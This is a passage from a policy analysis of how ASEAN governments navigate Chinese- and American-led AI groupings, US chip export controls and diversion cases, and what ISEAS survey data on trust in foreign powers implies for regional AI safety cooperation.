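| Myanmar | Signed 16 July 2026 | No | No |
| Philippines | Did not sign in July | No, but in Pax Silica since April 2026 | Yes |
| Singapore | Did not sign in July | Yes | Yes |
| Thailand | Did not sign in July | No | Yes |
| Timor-Leste | Did not sign in July | No | No |
| Vietnam | Signed 31 July 2026 | No | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the seven ASEAN countries that signed the WAICO agreement was among the first to sign in San Francisco. But six of the seven also belong to the group led by Japan, a close American ally, so they evidently don't think they have to choose between a Chinese-led body and a Japanese-led one.

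This hedging has been easy so far, because neither the Friends Group nor WAICO has asked much of the governments that joined. Singapore probably took on a larger burden by signing in San Francisco. Its economy depends on goods passing through its port, so stricter checks on sensitive technology would affect a larger share of its trade than of most countries' trade.

### What either grouping would do for safety

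On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a third document, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which is separate from the Paris summit statement of February 2025. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. Developers committed to disclosing known risks and having ways to shut down the models they control, and governments committed to offering whistleblowers confidential channels.

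These promises are voluntary, and qualifications such as "where appropriate" weaken several of them. Still, each one, if kept, could reveal a dangerous model or limit the damage it does. Japan signed, as did Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The governments of the United States, China and the ASEAN members did not. Sierra Leone also signed, which shows that a government can take part without a frontier developer or a large testing institute.

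The published aims of WAICO and Pax Silica include nothing so specific. If Laos's health ministry wanted to give rural clinics a chatbot that suggests drug doses in Lao, it might obtain an open-weight model, staff training and a common format for patient records through WAICO. But someone would still have to write the Lao test questions, find pharmacists to grade the answers and decide how many wrong doses are too many.

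If Laos were a member of Pax Silica, its partners might warn it about a compromised supplier or help it keep intruders out of the data centre, which could stop an outsider from altering the chatbot's answers. These measures would not detect a wrong dose that the chatbot had learned in training.

| Type of work | WAICO | Pax Silica after the San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of AI systems | General aim of safe and ethical AI; harmonised standards could include tests | Planned working group on security and resilience |
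| Development aid | Wider access, open-source software and capacity building | Planned working group on using AI; proposed fund for minerals, factories and chip supply |
| Supply-chain security | Not among its stated functions | Main purpose |

Pax Silica's security work could reduce some of the risks that frontier safety norms address, because a thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The Hiroshima code calls on developers to protect models against theft for this reason. But a model that is secure against theft can still be dangerous, for example if it helps customers commit fraud.

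WAICO's support for open-source software also has mixed effects. A ministry can keep running an open-weight model if relations with the supplier's government worsen, but anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The Paris signatories acknowledged this risk while supporting open models for research. WAICO will need a position on this risk if its members are to share powerful models.

Pax Silica may also create new uses of AI that need checking. The State Department has proposed a system called the Silicon Highway, which would use AI to assess the risk of cargo shipments and speed up those that qualify. It would start in Panama, and the department's guidance allows for expansion to other countries. If a port in Southeast Asia adopted the system, a small exporter could lose business because the software wrongly marked its goods as suspicious. As Bureaucracy Times points out, the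 plans leave questions about how accurate the system would be and how errors would be corrected. An ASEAN government could make an appeals process a condition of joining.

Smith argues that Pax Silica is a form of AI governance even though it works through investment rules and industrial agreements and sets no standards for models. Decisions about who supplies chips, minerals and computing influence which companies can build AI long before a regulator examines a product. Smith is right about power over the industry, and the argument applies equally to a Chinese-led body that sets technical standards. But control over suppliers makes AI safer only if someone uses it to do so. The Pax Silica partners could, for example, refuse to supply advanced chips to a developer that won't allow outside tests, though the declared tasks of the five working groups include no such condition.

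### What Beijing, Washington and ASEAN want

Beijing objects that Pax Silica divides the world. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, published in November 2026 by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is politicising the AI supply chain. It argues that excluding China will raise costs and slow innovation because AI depends on shared software, hardware made in many countries and varied markets.

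The charge of exclusivity is fair. The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but its signatories call themselves "aligned partners" and discuss economic coercion, non-market practices and hostile actors, which are all standard American complaints about China. The argument about cost is harder to judge, because a supply chain with several sources may cost more in normal years and much less in a crisis. China's state media also have an interest in presenting WAICO as the open alternative.

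The US State Department argues that no country can secure AI's foundations alone, and that partners need diverse, trusted suppliers. China processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers in many countries need, and it strengthened this argument when it restricted their export in 2025. A Southeast Asian government could accept the argument and still worry that moving to suppliers Washington trusts would leave it dependent on Washington.

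ASEAN governments mostly want to avoid choosing between the two groupings. According to Global Times, their leaders told Li in Manila that they were ready to deepen cooperation on AI. The same week, they welcomed offers from Japan, Australia and South Korea. ASEAN's Secretary-General had spoken at the Shanghai meeting in July, two days after the WAICO signing. Singapore, which signed in San Francisco, had earlier brought American and Chinese researchers together to write its AI safety research agenda.

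Whether governments can keep this up depends on how strictly the two groupings apply their rules. Suppose a university in Kuala Lumpur runs a WAICO training course for engineers from China and Laos on a cluster of American chips. Malaysia would consider the course useful, but an American official might see it as giving China access to sensitive technology, even if the class only learned how to test chatbots for bias. The university could use older hardware or a rented service with limited access, but it would then be designing a safety course around the rivalry.

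ASEAN would have an easier time if it kept safety work separate from both groupings. A test for dangerous medical advice in Khmer is equally useful for an American model and a Chinese one. ASEAN AI Safe could share such tests with all eleven members, whatever else they had signed. The Paris Declaration also describes the international network of AI testing institutes as a way to share evaluation results with more countries. Singapore belongs to that network and could pass results to its neighbours. Both routes would need money and staff, but neither would require a country to join a rival's supply chain.

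### Whether the US–China talks help

The United States and China began talking about AI in autumn 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, the news site Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account emphasised human control, which the two governments also discussed for military AI.

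These talks could help ASEAN governments. If Washington and Beijing agreed on even a few basic tests, a regulator in Jakarta could adopt them without appearing to take a side. American diplomats would also find it harder to object to Indonesian work with Chinese safety researchers while their own government was talking to them.

So far, though, the talks between the United States and China have continued alongside their rivalry. The ten Pax Silica partners signed their declaration days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Science and Technology Daily published its attack on the declaration on 25 November, after the meeting. The talks deal with incidents and guardrails, while much of the pressure on Southeast Asia comes from competition over chips, minerals, investment and markets. The two governments could therefore agree to warn each other about a runaway AI agent and still press Malaysia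 or the Philippines to buy from their preferred suppliers.

ASEAN is also not part of the dialogue. If an American or Chinese model caused a serious incident, the two governments might tell each other through their new channel within hours. A bank in Jakarta that used the same model would hear about it only if one of the governments or the developer chose to pass on the warning.

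## Chips, data centres and trade agreements as sources of pressure

Southeast Asia's data centres run advanced AI mostly on chips designed by American companies, above all Nvidia. US export law still applies to those chips after they are sold, so Washington can decide who in Johor or Bangkok may buy them and, since November 2026, whose workloads they may run. It can also use tariffs and investment to influence AI policy. So far it has used this leverage mainly to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and hardly at all to make AI models safer.

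### American chip controls since 2025

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand could then usually buy advanced chips without a US licence. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US export-control office, reminded exporters that companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needed a licence wherever they operated.

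Chinese companies could still rent the chips. *Beyond the Matrix*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a June 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centres and used the restricted chips there to develop Chinese models.

The United States moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) sets out two new controls. The first requires sellers to have a licence to supply advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Sales to buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the seller meets certain reporting requirements.

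The second control applies worldwide. Sellers need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Myanmar. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly:

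$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. A data centre would therefore reach the threshold with about 760 H100s working for Chinese customers, or with a smaller number of newer chips. Linked data centres count as one. Computing for shop and social media recommendation systems is exempt.

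Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may lose access to American chips in future.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (US, January 2025) | Worldwide licensing of advanced chips | Never enforced; formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
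| Control on Chinese-owned buyers (US) | Licence for advanced chips, wherever the buyer operates | In force |
| Malaysian permit rule (July 2025) | Permit before American AI chips leave Malaysia | In force |
| Country licences (US, November 2026) | Licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with an exemption for American buyers | In force; comments open until January 2027 |
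| Remote-access control (US, November 2026) | Licence for chips that provide large-scale computing to Chinese companies | In force; February deadline for existing services |

The exemption for American companies could deepen the region's dependence on them. YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate that runs data centres as an Nvidia partner, now needs its supplier to get a licence for new chips. Microsoft doesn't need this, provided the required reports are filed properly. If Malaysia's health ministry wants computing power without a licensing delay, it may find it easiest to rent from Microsoft.

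Joining an American grouping did not stop the bureau from naming Singapore as a diversion risk. The bureau released the rule on 15 November, the same day that Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration.

The bureau also plans to monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. A government that enforces the rule poorly could therefore put its other exports at risk.

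### What Malaysia checks

Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance US-origin AI chips. A company that wants to move a server containing these chips from Johor to Jakarta must apply before shipping it. The rule does not cover a customer in Shanghai who uses the same server over the internet.

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres disclose their end users, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Nvidia, however, requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services.

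Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December that the country had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia AI chip importers. He asked how Washington expected enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia could put the list in a public registry and check that the chips have not left the country. It could also require importers to register with its customs service without waiting for Washington.

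### Two diversion cases

Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip that servers containing Nvidia chips were being sent to Malaysia and perhaps onwards. Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025. They accuse the men of lying to server suppliers about who would use the machines, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026). The suppliers are Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Police have seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million.

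The case has since grown to five people and six companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reported that the fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, received 41 charges over 917 servers on 13 November 2026. The case had not reached a verdict. It relies on Singapore's own fraud and money laundering laws, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone broke American export law or that a chip reached China.

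The second case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). On 23 November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List. American companies now need a licence to send them any controlled goods, software or technology, and will probably not get one.

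The US government based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not allege that diversion had been proved, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), which quotes the legal notice. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. The company has described its business as lawful, and Alibaba denies that its listed subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips. American and Singaporean investigations continue.

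The governments have had trouble sharing evidence. Singapore complained on 12 November that it had received limited information or help from the United States in its 2025 investigation. Two days earlier, Johari had said that Malaysia was not investigating Megaspeed's local company because it had no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Yet Malaysia acted immediately on the American listing, before any Malaysian court had considered the finding of risk, and told data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

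### The reciprocal trade agreements

Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia signed one in February 2026. Both governments accepted conditions in return for lower tariffs than President Donald Trump had threatened. Indonesia agreed to consult Washington before entering "digital trade pacts that could jeopardise American interests" (Yuniar, 2026, *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act*). Malaysia accepted a similar duty and agreed to cooperate with American export controls.

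Indonesia has to consult American officials but doesn't need their permission, so it could hear their objections and sign anyway. But the talks would give Washington early notice and a chance to threaten a penalty, such as a higher tariff. The clause on export controls affects Malaysia more directly, because Washington can change those controls without renegotiating the trade agreement.

Neither agreement took effect on signature, because each government first has to complete its domestic procedures and notify the other. The clauses therefore have political weight before they are legally binding. The US Supreme Court also weakened the bargain in February 2026, when it ruled that the emergency law behind Trump's country-by-country tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling partly removed the threat under which Malaysia and Indonesia had negotiated, although Washington has other legal ways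 to impose tariffs.

Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026. Five days later, Yuniar reported that analysts thought this might test the consultation clause in Indonesia's trade agreement and limit the country's access to American models and technology.

The clause probably did not cover WAICO, even if it was already in force. Digital trade agreements usually deal with matters such as data flows, electronic payments and customs duties on digital products, while WAICO's published aims are mostly about cooperation, access to AI and technical standards. American officials could argue that common standards would favour Chinese suppliers and so affect trade, but this would stretch the usual meaning of a trade agreement. DEFA, ASEAN's own digital agreement, fits the description far better, although it threatens American interests less because it is among ASEAN members.

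American officials who object can still raise the matter before Indonesia ratifies the WAICO agreement.

Four months after the WAICO signing, the United States included Indonesia in its new chip licensing rule. This is weak evidence of retaliation, because the bureau's stated reason was the risk of diversion. The rule also covers Singapore and Thailand, which did not sign the WAICO agreement in July, and omits Brunei, which did. Its coverage matches the locations of data centres more closely than WAICO's membership. Analysts fear a penalty, but the Indonesian case does not yet show that Washington has imposed one.

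### Johor and Batam

Malaysia has a lot to lose if its chip supply stops. It approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of all approved investment (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). It approved RM1.25 billion in the whole of 2021. Much of the building is in Johor, the state next to Singapore.

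Most of this capacity does not exist yet. Johari put the combined maximum power demand of the country's 117 data centre projects at about 23,500 megawatts. Teoh puts current capacity at 1,400 megawatts and reports an industry estimate that about half of it serves the Chinese market.

Before the rule came out, bankers told Teoh that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, perhaps for up to six months. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia might never materialise. Both accounts come from anonymous industry sources who spoke within weeks of the first shock, so they are better evidence of worry than of lasting damage. Data centres that mainly serve American or local customers should be less exposed.

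Batam, an Indonesian island a short ferry ride from Singapore, attracts data centres for much the same reasons as Johor. It offers more land than Singapore and is close to the city's networks and customers. The November rule covers Indonesia too, so developers can't avoid the licence requirement by moving a project from Johor to Batam.

Chinese investment gives Malaysia a reason to resist some American demands. China and Singapore each contributed about RM38 billion of Malaysia's approved investment in those nine months, compared with about RM60 billion from the United States. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its RM233 billion semiconductor trade with the United States. But he rejected conditions that would stop China from investing or producing chips in Malaysia.

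### The hub at New Clark City

The Philippines depends on the United States in a different way, because it wants American help to build a new industry. The government has agreed to develop a manufacturing and data hub under Pax Silica at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. The site would cover roughly 1,600 hectares.

Government estimates put the hub's water use at up to 90 million litres a day, as Maxwell reported. That would supply 600,000 people using 150 litres each. Opponents also fear that the hub will strain the electricity supply. Demand for power will depend heavily on how the site is divided between factories and data centres, which need power day and night.

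More than 70 organisations have formed the Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Farmers, students and activists argue that the hub could strain local supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Making AI models safer would not resolve their objections, which concern land, water and consent.

The Philippine government could still use the project to promote AI safety, because it has the most bargaining power before construction begins. It could ask for a small share of the hub's computing power for a national testing team, or require operators to report serious incidents to a Philippine agency. It could also publish the water and power agreements so that residents could check them. If ministers use all their bargaining power to secure jobs and investment, such conditions will be much harder to add later.

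### Whether chip controls help safety governance

A safety regulator could use much of the information that chip controls require companies to collect. The new American rule requires data centres to check who owns their customers, with a threshold based on how much computing those customers receive. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A customer with 760 H100s running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed would need a little over six months to reach that level. Companies would therefore already be checking many of the customers able to train such models.

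A regulator in Malaysia could build on those checks by requiring data centres to report any customer above the threshold, whatever its nationality. It could then ask that customer what it was training and how it tested the result. After a serious incident, the records could help investigators find out where a model had run.

Malaysia said on 12 November that it was considering a law to supervise data centres and the use of high-performance chips, according to 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, a Korean news report that cites Reuters. Such a law could cover the safety of models as well as the location of chips, but the government has not said that it will.

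The American controls depend more on a customer's nationality than on its conduct. An American company could train a dangerous model in Johor on chips that are exempt from the country licence, while a data centre would need a licence to provide a Chinese hospital group with as much computing power for harmless research. The bureau's summary of the rule covers ownership, diversion and military uses of AI, but includes no requirement to test models.

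Exporters report this information to Washington, so Malaysia had to ask for the names of companies importing chips into its own territory. Better records would therefore be of little use to Malaysia's safety officials unless the United States shared them or Malaysia collected its own.

The evidence is stronger that the controls turn governance into alignment with the United States. Malaysia planned to notify all 117 projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It then cut off the Megaspeed companies on the basis of an American listing. Malaysia's general AI guidelines, by contrast, remain voluntary. The country moved faster on the chip rule because ignoring it could destroy much of its data centre industry, whereas ignoring a safety guideline has few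 consequences.

It is less clear that chip controls have made governments wary of foreign inspection. According to the American government's timeline, summarised in Bot Mutiny, in June 2025 American agents working with Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its former head. Malaysia has asked Washington for more information and promised to cooperate. Anwar refused to accept limits on Chinese investment but did not rule out inspections.

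A foreign safety tester may still face more suspicion than before. A team that wants to evaluate a model in a Johor data centre might need the customer's name, the number of chips and records of how the customer used them. An export-control investigator would want the same facts. The data centre's operator could reasonably fear that if it answered the safety team honestly, the information would reach US officials and it would lose its chip supply. A written agreement that limits the use of test data to safety would reduce that fear, especially if a Malaysian agency held the records.

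## Whom the region trusts, and what trust changes

A data centre operator in Johor who answers a safety tester's questions needs some assurance about where the answers will go. Governments need the same assurance from one another. How much they need to trust a partner depends on what they hand over, whether they could detect misuse and whether they could undo it.

### What each kind of cooperation puts at risk

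Agreeing on vocabulary takes almost no trust. If Vietnam and Japan settle on a shared definition of "serious incident", neither has to reveal secrets to the other, and either can drop the definition later. Matching two voluntary codes or sending officials to a workshop carries little more risk. Much of what ASEAN has agreed with its partners on AI is of this kind.

Reporting incidents is riskier. If an AI agent at a Thai electricity company shut down a substation by mistake, a prompt report could help companies in Malaysia avoid the same fault. But the report could also help an attacker until the Thai company repaired the fault, and a foreign government might use it to press Thailand to change suppliers. Thailand could leave out the company's name or wait until the repair was finished, though a late warning would protect fewer people.

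Test results carry similar risks when they concern a system that a ministry still uses. They also reveal what a country's testers can and cannot detect. The receiving government worries that the sender may have left out bad results about its own companies.

Access to a model can require the most trust, because anyone who copies a model's weights can keep them forever. Southeast Asian governments would usually be the ones asking for access, since the frontier developers are American and Chinese. A developer that lent a Hanoi laboratory a version with weakened safeguards would have to trust the laboratory not to leak it or let an intruder steal it. The developer could instead keep the model on its own computers and let the testers send questions, but it would then see from those questions what the Vietnamese government was worried about.

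A state that accepts another state's certificate relies on that state's competence and honesty. If Indonesia accepted Singapore's approval of a diagnostic tool, a careless check in Singapore could harm Indonesian patients. Indonesia could limit the risk by retesting a few approved tools each year and withdrawing its acceptance if they failed.

Inspectors need to enter a building, where they may notice things they didn't come to see, such as who the customers are, how much hardware there is and where security is weak. The host can restrict their route and notes, but not what they remember.

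### How ISEAS measures trust

The yearly survey by the Singapore research institute ISEAS is the most useful source on how far influential Southeast Asians trust foreign powers. *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 2,008 people from all eleven ASEAN countries. The survey ran online in seven languages from 5 January to 20 February 2026.

ISEAS looked for respondents in business, government, research, civil society, the media and international organisations, partly through survey panels, and screened them for knowledge of ASEAN and interest in current affairs, so the sample was not random. About 43% of respondents worked in the private sector and 21% in government.

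The regional averages give every country equal weight, because each has an equal say in ASEAN. Singapore supplied 246 respondents and Timor-Leste about 67, so each Timorese answer counts almost four times as much as a Singaporean one. ISEAS included Timor-Leste in the averages for the first time that year.

ISEAS measured trust by asking respondents how confident they were that a power would "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance. It counted "confident" and "very confident" as trust. This is quite different from strategic trust, since a person could believe Japan does good in the world and still not want Japanese inspectors in a government data centre.

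None of the survey's questions was about AI. The closest was about DEFA, the ASEAN digital trade agreement, which was still under negotiation. About 45% of respondents expected it to contribute significantly to digital skills and regional digital trade, while 21% thought differences in standards and skills would limit its effect on trade. The survey therefore can't show whether respondents would trust China with an AI incident report or the United States with an AI test result.

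An elite survey can't show what the general public thinks or what a cabinet will decide. Only about 28 of the Indonesian respondents worked in government. Because the sample isn't random, ISEAS can't calculate an ordinary margin of error, and a change from one year to the next may partly reflect a change in who answered.

### Trust in five powers

Japan was the most trusted power by almost ten percentage points. The last two columns show percentages of those who trusted or distrusted each power, not of all respondents.

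| Power | Trust | Distrust | Most common reason for trust | Most common reason for distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 65.6% | 15.7% | Respects and champions international law (41.4%) | Distracted by domestic affairs and its neighbours (38.3%) |
| EU | 55.9% | 22.3% | Respects and champions international law (34.8%) | Distracted by internal affairs (35.1%) |
| United States | 44.0% | 35.5% | Has the resources and will to lead (32.5%) | Could use its power to threaten the respondent's country (35.0%) |
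| China | 39.8% | 35.2% | Has the resources and will to lead (47.8%) | Could use its power to threaten the respondent's country (43.8%) |
| India | 38.5% | 34.1% | Respects and champions international law (30.1%) | Lacks the capacity or will to lead (33.6%) |

The reasons for distrust matter more for safety cooperation than the ranking does. A distracted partner may answer an incident report late, while one that wants to threaten the sender may use the report against it. Combining the two sets of answers country by country shows that about 16% of all respondents distrusted China mainly because it could threaten their country, compared with about 13% for the United States and under 2% for Japan.

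Japan's lead in trust varies across the region. Trust in Japan ranged from 77.3% in the Philippines to 47.9% in Indonesia, where it had fallen from 61.5% a year earlier. Indonesia has Southeast Asia's largest population and economy, so a regional safety scheme that depended on Japan's reputation would be weakest in the country where it could have the most effect.

### The choice between China and the United States

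ISEAS also asked whether ASEAN should choose China or the United States if it were forced to align with one. Respondents chose China by 52.0% to 48.0%. The United States had led by 52.3% to 47.7% in 2025, and China by 50.5% to 49.5% in 2024, according to Malay Mail (2026). Without Timor-Leste, which was added this year, China's share would have been 51.4%.

Most press coverage focused on this question, but few respondents wanted the situation it describes. When ISEAS asked how ASEAN should respond to the rivalry, more than half wanted ASEAN to become more resilient and united, and only 6.3% said it had to choose a side. ISEAS director Ng Chee Khern said the result was not a "wholesale strategic pivot" to Beijing, according to The Nation Thailand's *ASEAN survey finds China overtaking US as strategic partner* (2026).

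The country figures support him. In Indonesia, 80.1% chose China, although more people there distrusted China than trusted it. In Singapore, China's share rose from 47.1% to 66.3% in a year, but only 36.6% trusted it. About 62% of respondents in each country distrusted the United States, so many were probably rejecting the United States more than they were choosing China.

*When US Leadership Loses Its Sheen*, a Fulcrum commentary by Joanne Lin, who co-wrote the survey, attributes the loss of confidence largely to tariffs and unpredictable policy. Among respondents who expected relations with the United States to improve, 43.4% said that sanctions, tariffs and other trade measures could most damage their good impression of the country. A government that worries about tariffs also has reason to worry that Washington might use other things as leverage, including information that government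 gives to American safety officials.

### Preferences compared with membership

If elite opinion guided governments, countries whose elites preferred China should have been more likely to sign the agreement creating WAICO, the Chinese-led AI organisation, and those whose elites preferred the United States more likely to join Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group.

| Country | Chose China over the US | Trust China | Trust the US | Trust Japan | Grouping joined |
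|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80.1% | 36.0% | 17.3% | 47.9% | WAICO |
| Malaysia | 68.0% | 36.1% | 26.8% | 53.0% | WAICO |
| Singapore | 66.3% | 36.6% | 15.1% | 51.6% | Pax Silica |
| Timor-Leste | 58.2% | 34.3% | 62.6% | 68.7% | Neither, as far as is known |
| Thailand | 55.0% | 39.8% | 39.2% | 69.0% | Neither, as far as is known |
| Brunei | 53.5% | 55.5% | 54.2% | 72.9% | WAICO |
| Laos | 49.7% | 60.7% | 53.6% | 76.7% | WAICO |
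| Vietnam | 40.8% | 27.2% | 48.9% | 67.9% | WAICO |
| Cambodia | 39.0% | 55.0% | 55.5% | 72.0% | WAICO |
| Myanmar | 38.6% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 64.5% | WAICO |
| Philippines | 23.2% | 15.2% | 56.4% | 77.3% | Pax Silica |

Respondents' forced choice between China and the United States barely predicts whether their country signed the WAICO agreement. Three of the six countries that preferred China signed, compared with four of the five that preferred the United States. On average, 53% of respondents chose China in the seven countries that signed, compared with 51% in the four that did not.

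Trust in China is a slightly better predictor of which countries signed. The four countries where it was highest all signed, and the Philippines, where it was lowest, did not. But Vietnam, where it was second-lowest, also signed, and with only eleven countries, a pattern this weak could easily be due to chance.

Trust in the United States and Japan is also a poor guide to which groupings a government joins. Respondents in Singapore trusted the United States least and those in Timor-Leste trusted it most, yet Singapore's government signed the San Francisco Declaration and Timor-Leste's joined neither grouping. Myanmar and Timor-Leste were the only ASEAN members that had not joined Japan's Hiroshima Process Friends Group by the end of 2025, but respondents in both trusted Japan more than those in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, which had joined.

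The survey came before the signings, so opinion may have shifted in between. Kurlantzick (2026), in *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China*, argues that the Iran war, which began after the survey, made the region angrier with Washington by causing a severe energy shortage in Asia. Vietnamese and Cambodian respondents might therefore have viewed the United States less favourably by July. But such a shift could not explain Singapore, whose government moved closer to Washington.

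### Why governments join partners they distrust

Vietnam is the strongest example of hedging. It has a maritime dispute and a long border with China, so it has reasons both to fear China and to stay on good terms with it. Only 27.2% of respondents in Vietnam trusted China, but 43.4% expected relations with it to improve over the next three years. By signing the WAICO agreement after joining Japan's group, Vietnam gained a tie to each side with few drawbacks.

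Hedging is a hard explanation to disprove, however, because it can account for almost any result. A government can be described as hedging if it joins both sides or if it joins neither, as Thailand apparently has. No government has yet clearly made demanding commitments to both rivals through the AI groupings.

Material need explains Singapore's position better than trust does. Singapore depends on American chips and on trade through its port, so its leaders can dislike American policy as much as the survey's respondents do and still want to join the partners' discussions of supply-chain security. Need probably mattered in the Philippines too, where the government wanted an industrial hub, though Filipino respondents also favoured the United States.

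Poorer countries may have wanted the practical help that WAICO promised. A Cambodian minister might sign to get more projects like the Chinese-backed farming platform, without sharing or opposing the views of Cambodia's business community. This is an inference from the countries' circumstances. Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a Chinese report on the later signings, names the officials who signed but does not give any government's reasons for signing.

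In Myanmar, the gap between elites and government is probably the main explanation. More than half of the country's respondents worked in the private sector, and only about 30 worked for the government. Their preference for the United States is weak evidence of what the country's rulers prefer. Western governments have sanctioned those rulers, who have few other partners as powerful as China.

Indonesia has a different gap, between respondents' views and government policy. Indonesian respondents were the most likely to want ASEAN to discourage members from joining outside groupings, at 44.5%. Their government had joined BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, a year before the survey, and signed the WAICO agreement five months after the survey closed.

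A simpler reason for the poor match is that signing either text required very little trust. Neither text requires a government to share an incident report, hand over a model or admit an inspector. Membership therefore shows whom a government is willing to meet, and the survey may predict riskier acts, such as sharing a model, better than it predicts membership.

The few recorded cases of riskier cooperation suggest that dependence on a country can lead governments to cooperate with it even where public trust is low. Only 24.0% of Singapore's respondents trusted the United States in the 2025 survey, but Singaporean police worked with American agents to inspect the cloud company Megaspeed in June 2025, according to the American account. Malaysia, where 26.8% of respondents trusted the United States in 2026, cut Megaspeed off soon after Washington blacklisted it.

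Pressure of this kind works best when the stronger state knows what to ask for. American agents knew which company they wanted to inspect. A safety official abroad usually won't know that a hospital's chatbot in Kuala Lumpur has started giving dangerous advice, and must rely on the hospital or the Malaysian government to volunteer the information. Trust probably matters most for this kind of voluntary reporting, but no survey has tested that for AI.

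### The case for Japan as a broker

Lin and Martinus, who co-wrote the survey, argue in Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia* that middle powers can bring states together around particular problems when larger institutions are stuck, and give the Hiroshima Process as an example. They say such coalitions can move faster and build technical skills, and that joining them seems less like choosing sides because they start from a practical need. In their view, Japan and the EU offer credibility on rules "without strategic pressure".

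In AI safety, a broker could carry information between governments that don't want to deal with each other directly. Suppose testers in Jakarta and Manila separately find that an American chatbot recommends dangerous drug doses. They could send their test questions to Japan's AI Safety Institute, which would remove the names, repeat the tests and take the problem to the developer. The developer might take a G7 government's institute more seriously than a single Southeast Asian ministry. Japan could also send the developer's answer to the rest of ASEAN.

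Japan has done something similar before, when it proposed and led negotiations on ReCAAP, an agreement against piracy and armed robbery at sea in Asia, which the parties finalised in Tokyo in 2004. Members report attacks to a centre in Singapore, which warns the others. The early parties included China, India, South Korea, Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, according to the shipping site Infomarine. So China was willing to join a security arrangement that Japan had started.

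ReCAAP also shows the limits of this approach. Indonesia and Malaysia, which border the Strait of Malacca, have not joined, partly because of concerns about sovereignty. Cooperation is also easier on piracy, a shared threat, than on AI incidents, which may embarrass an American or Chinese company that its government wants to protect.

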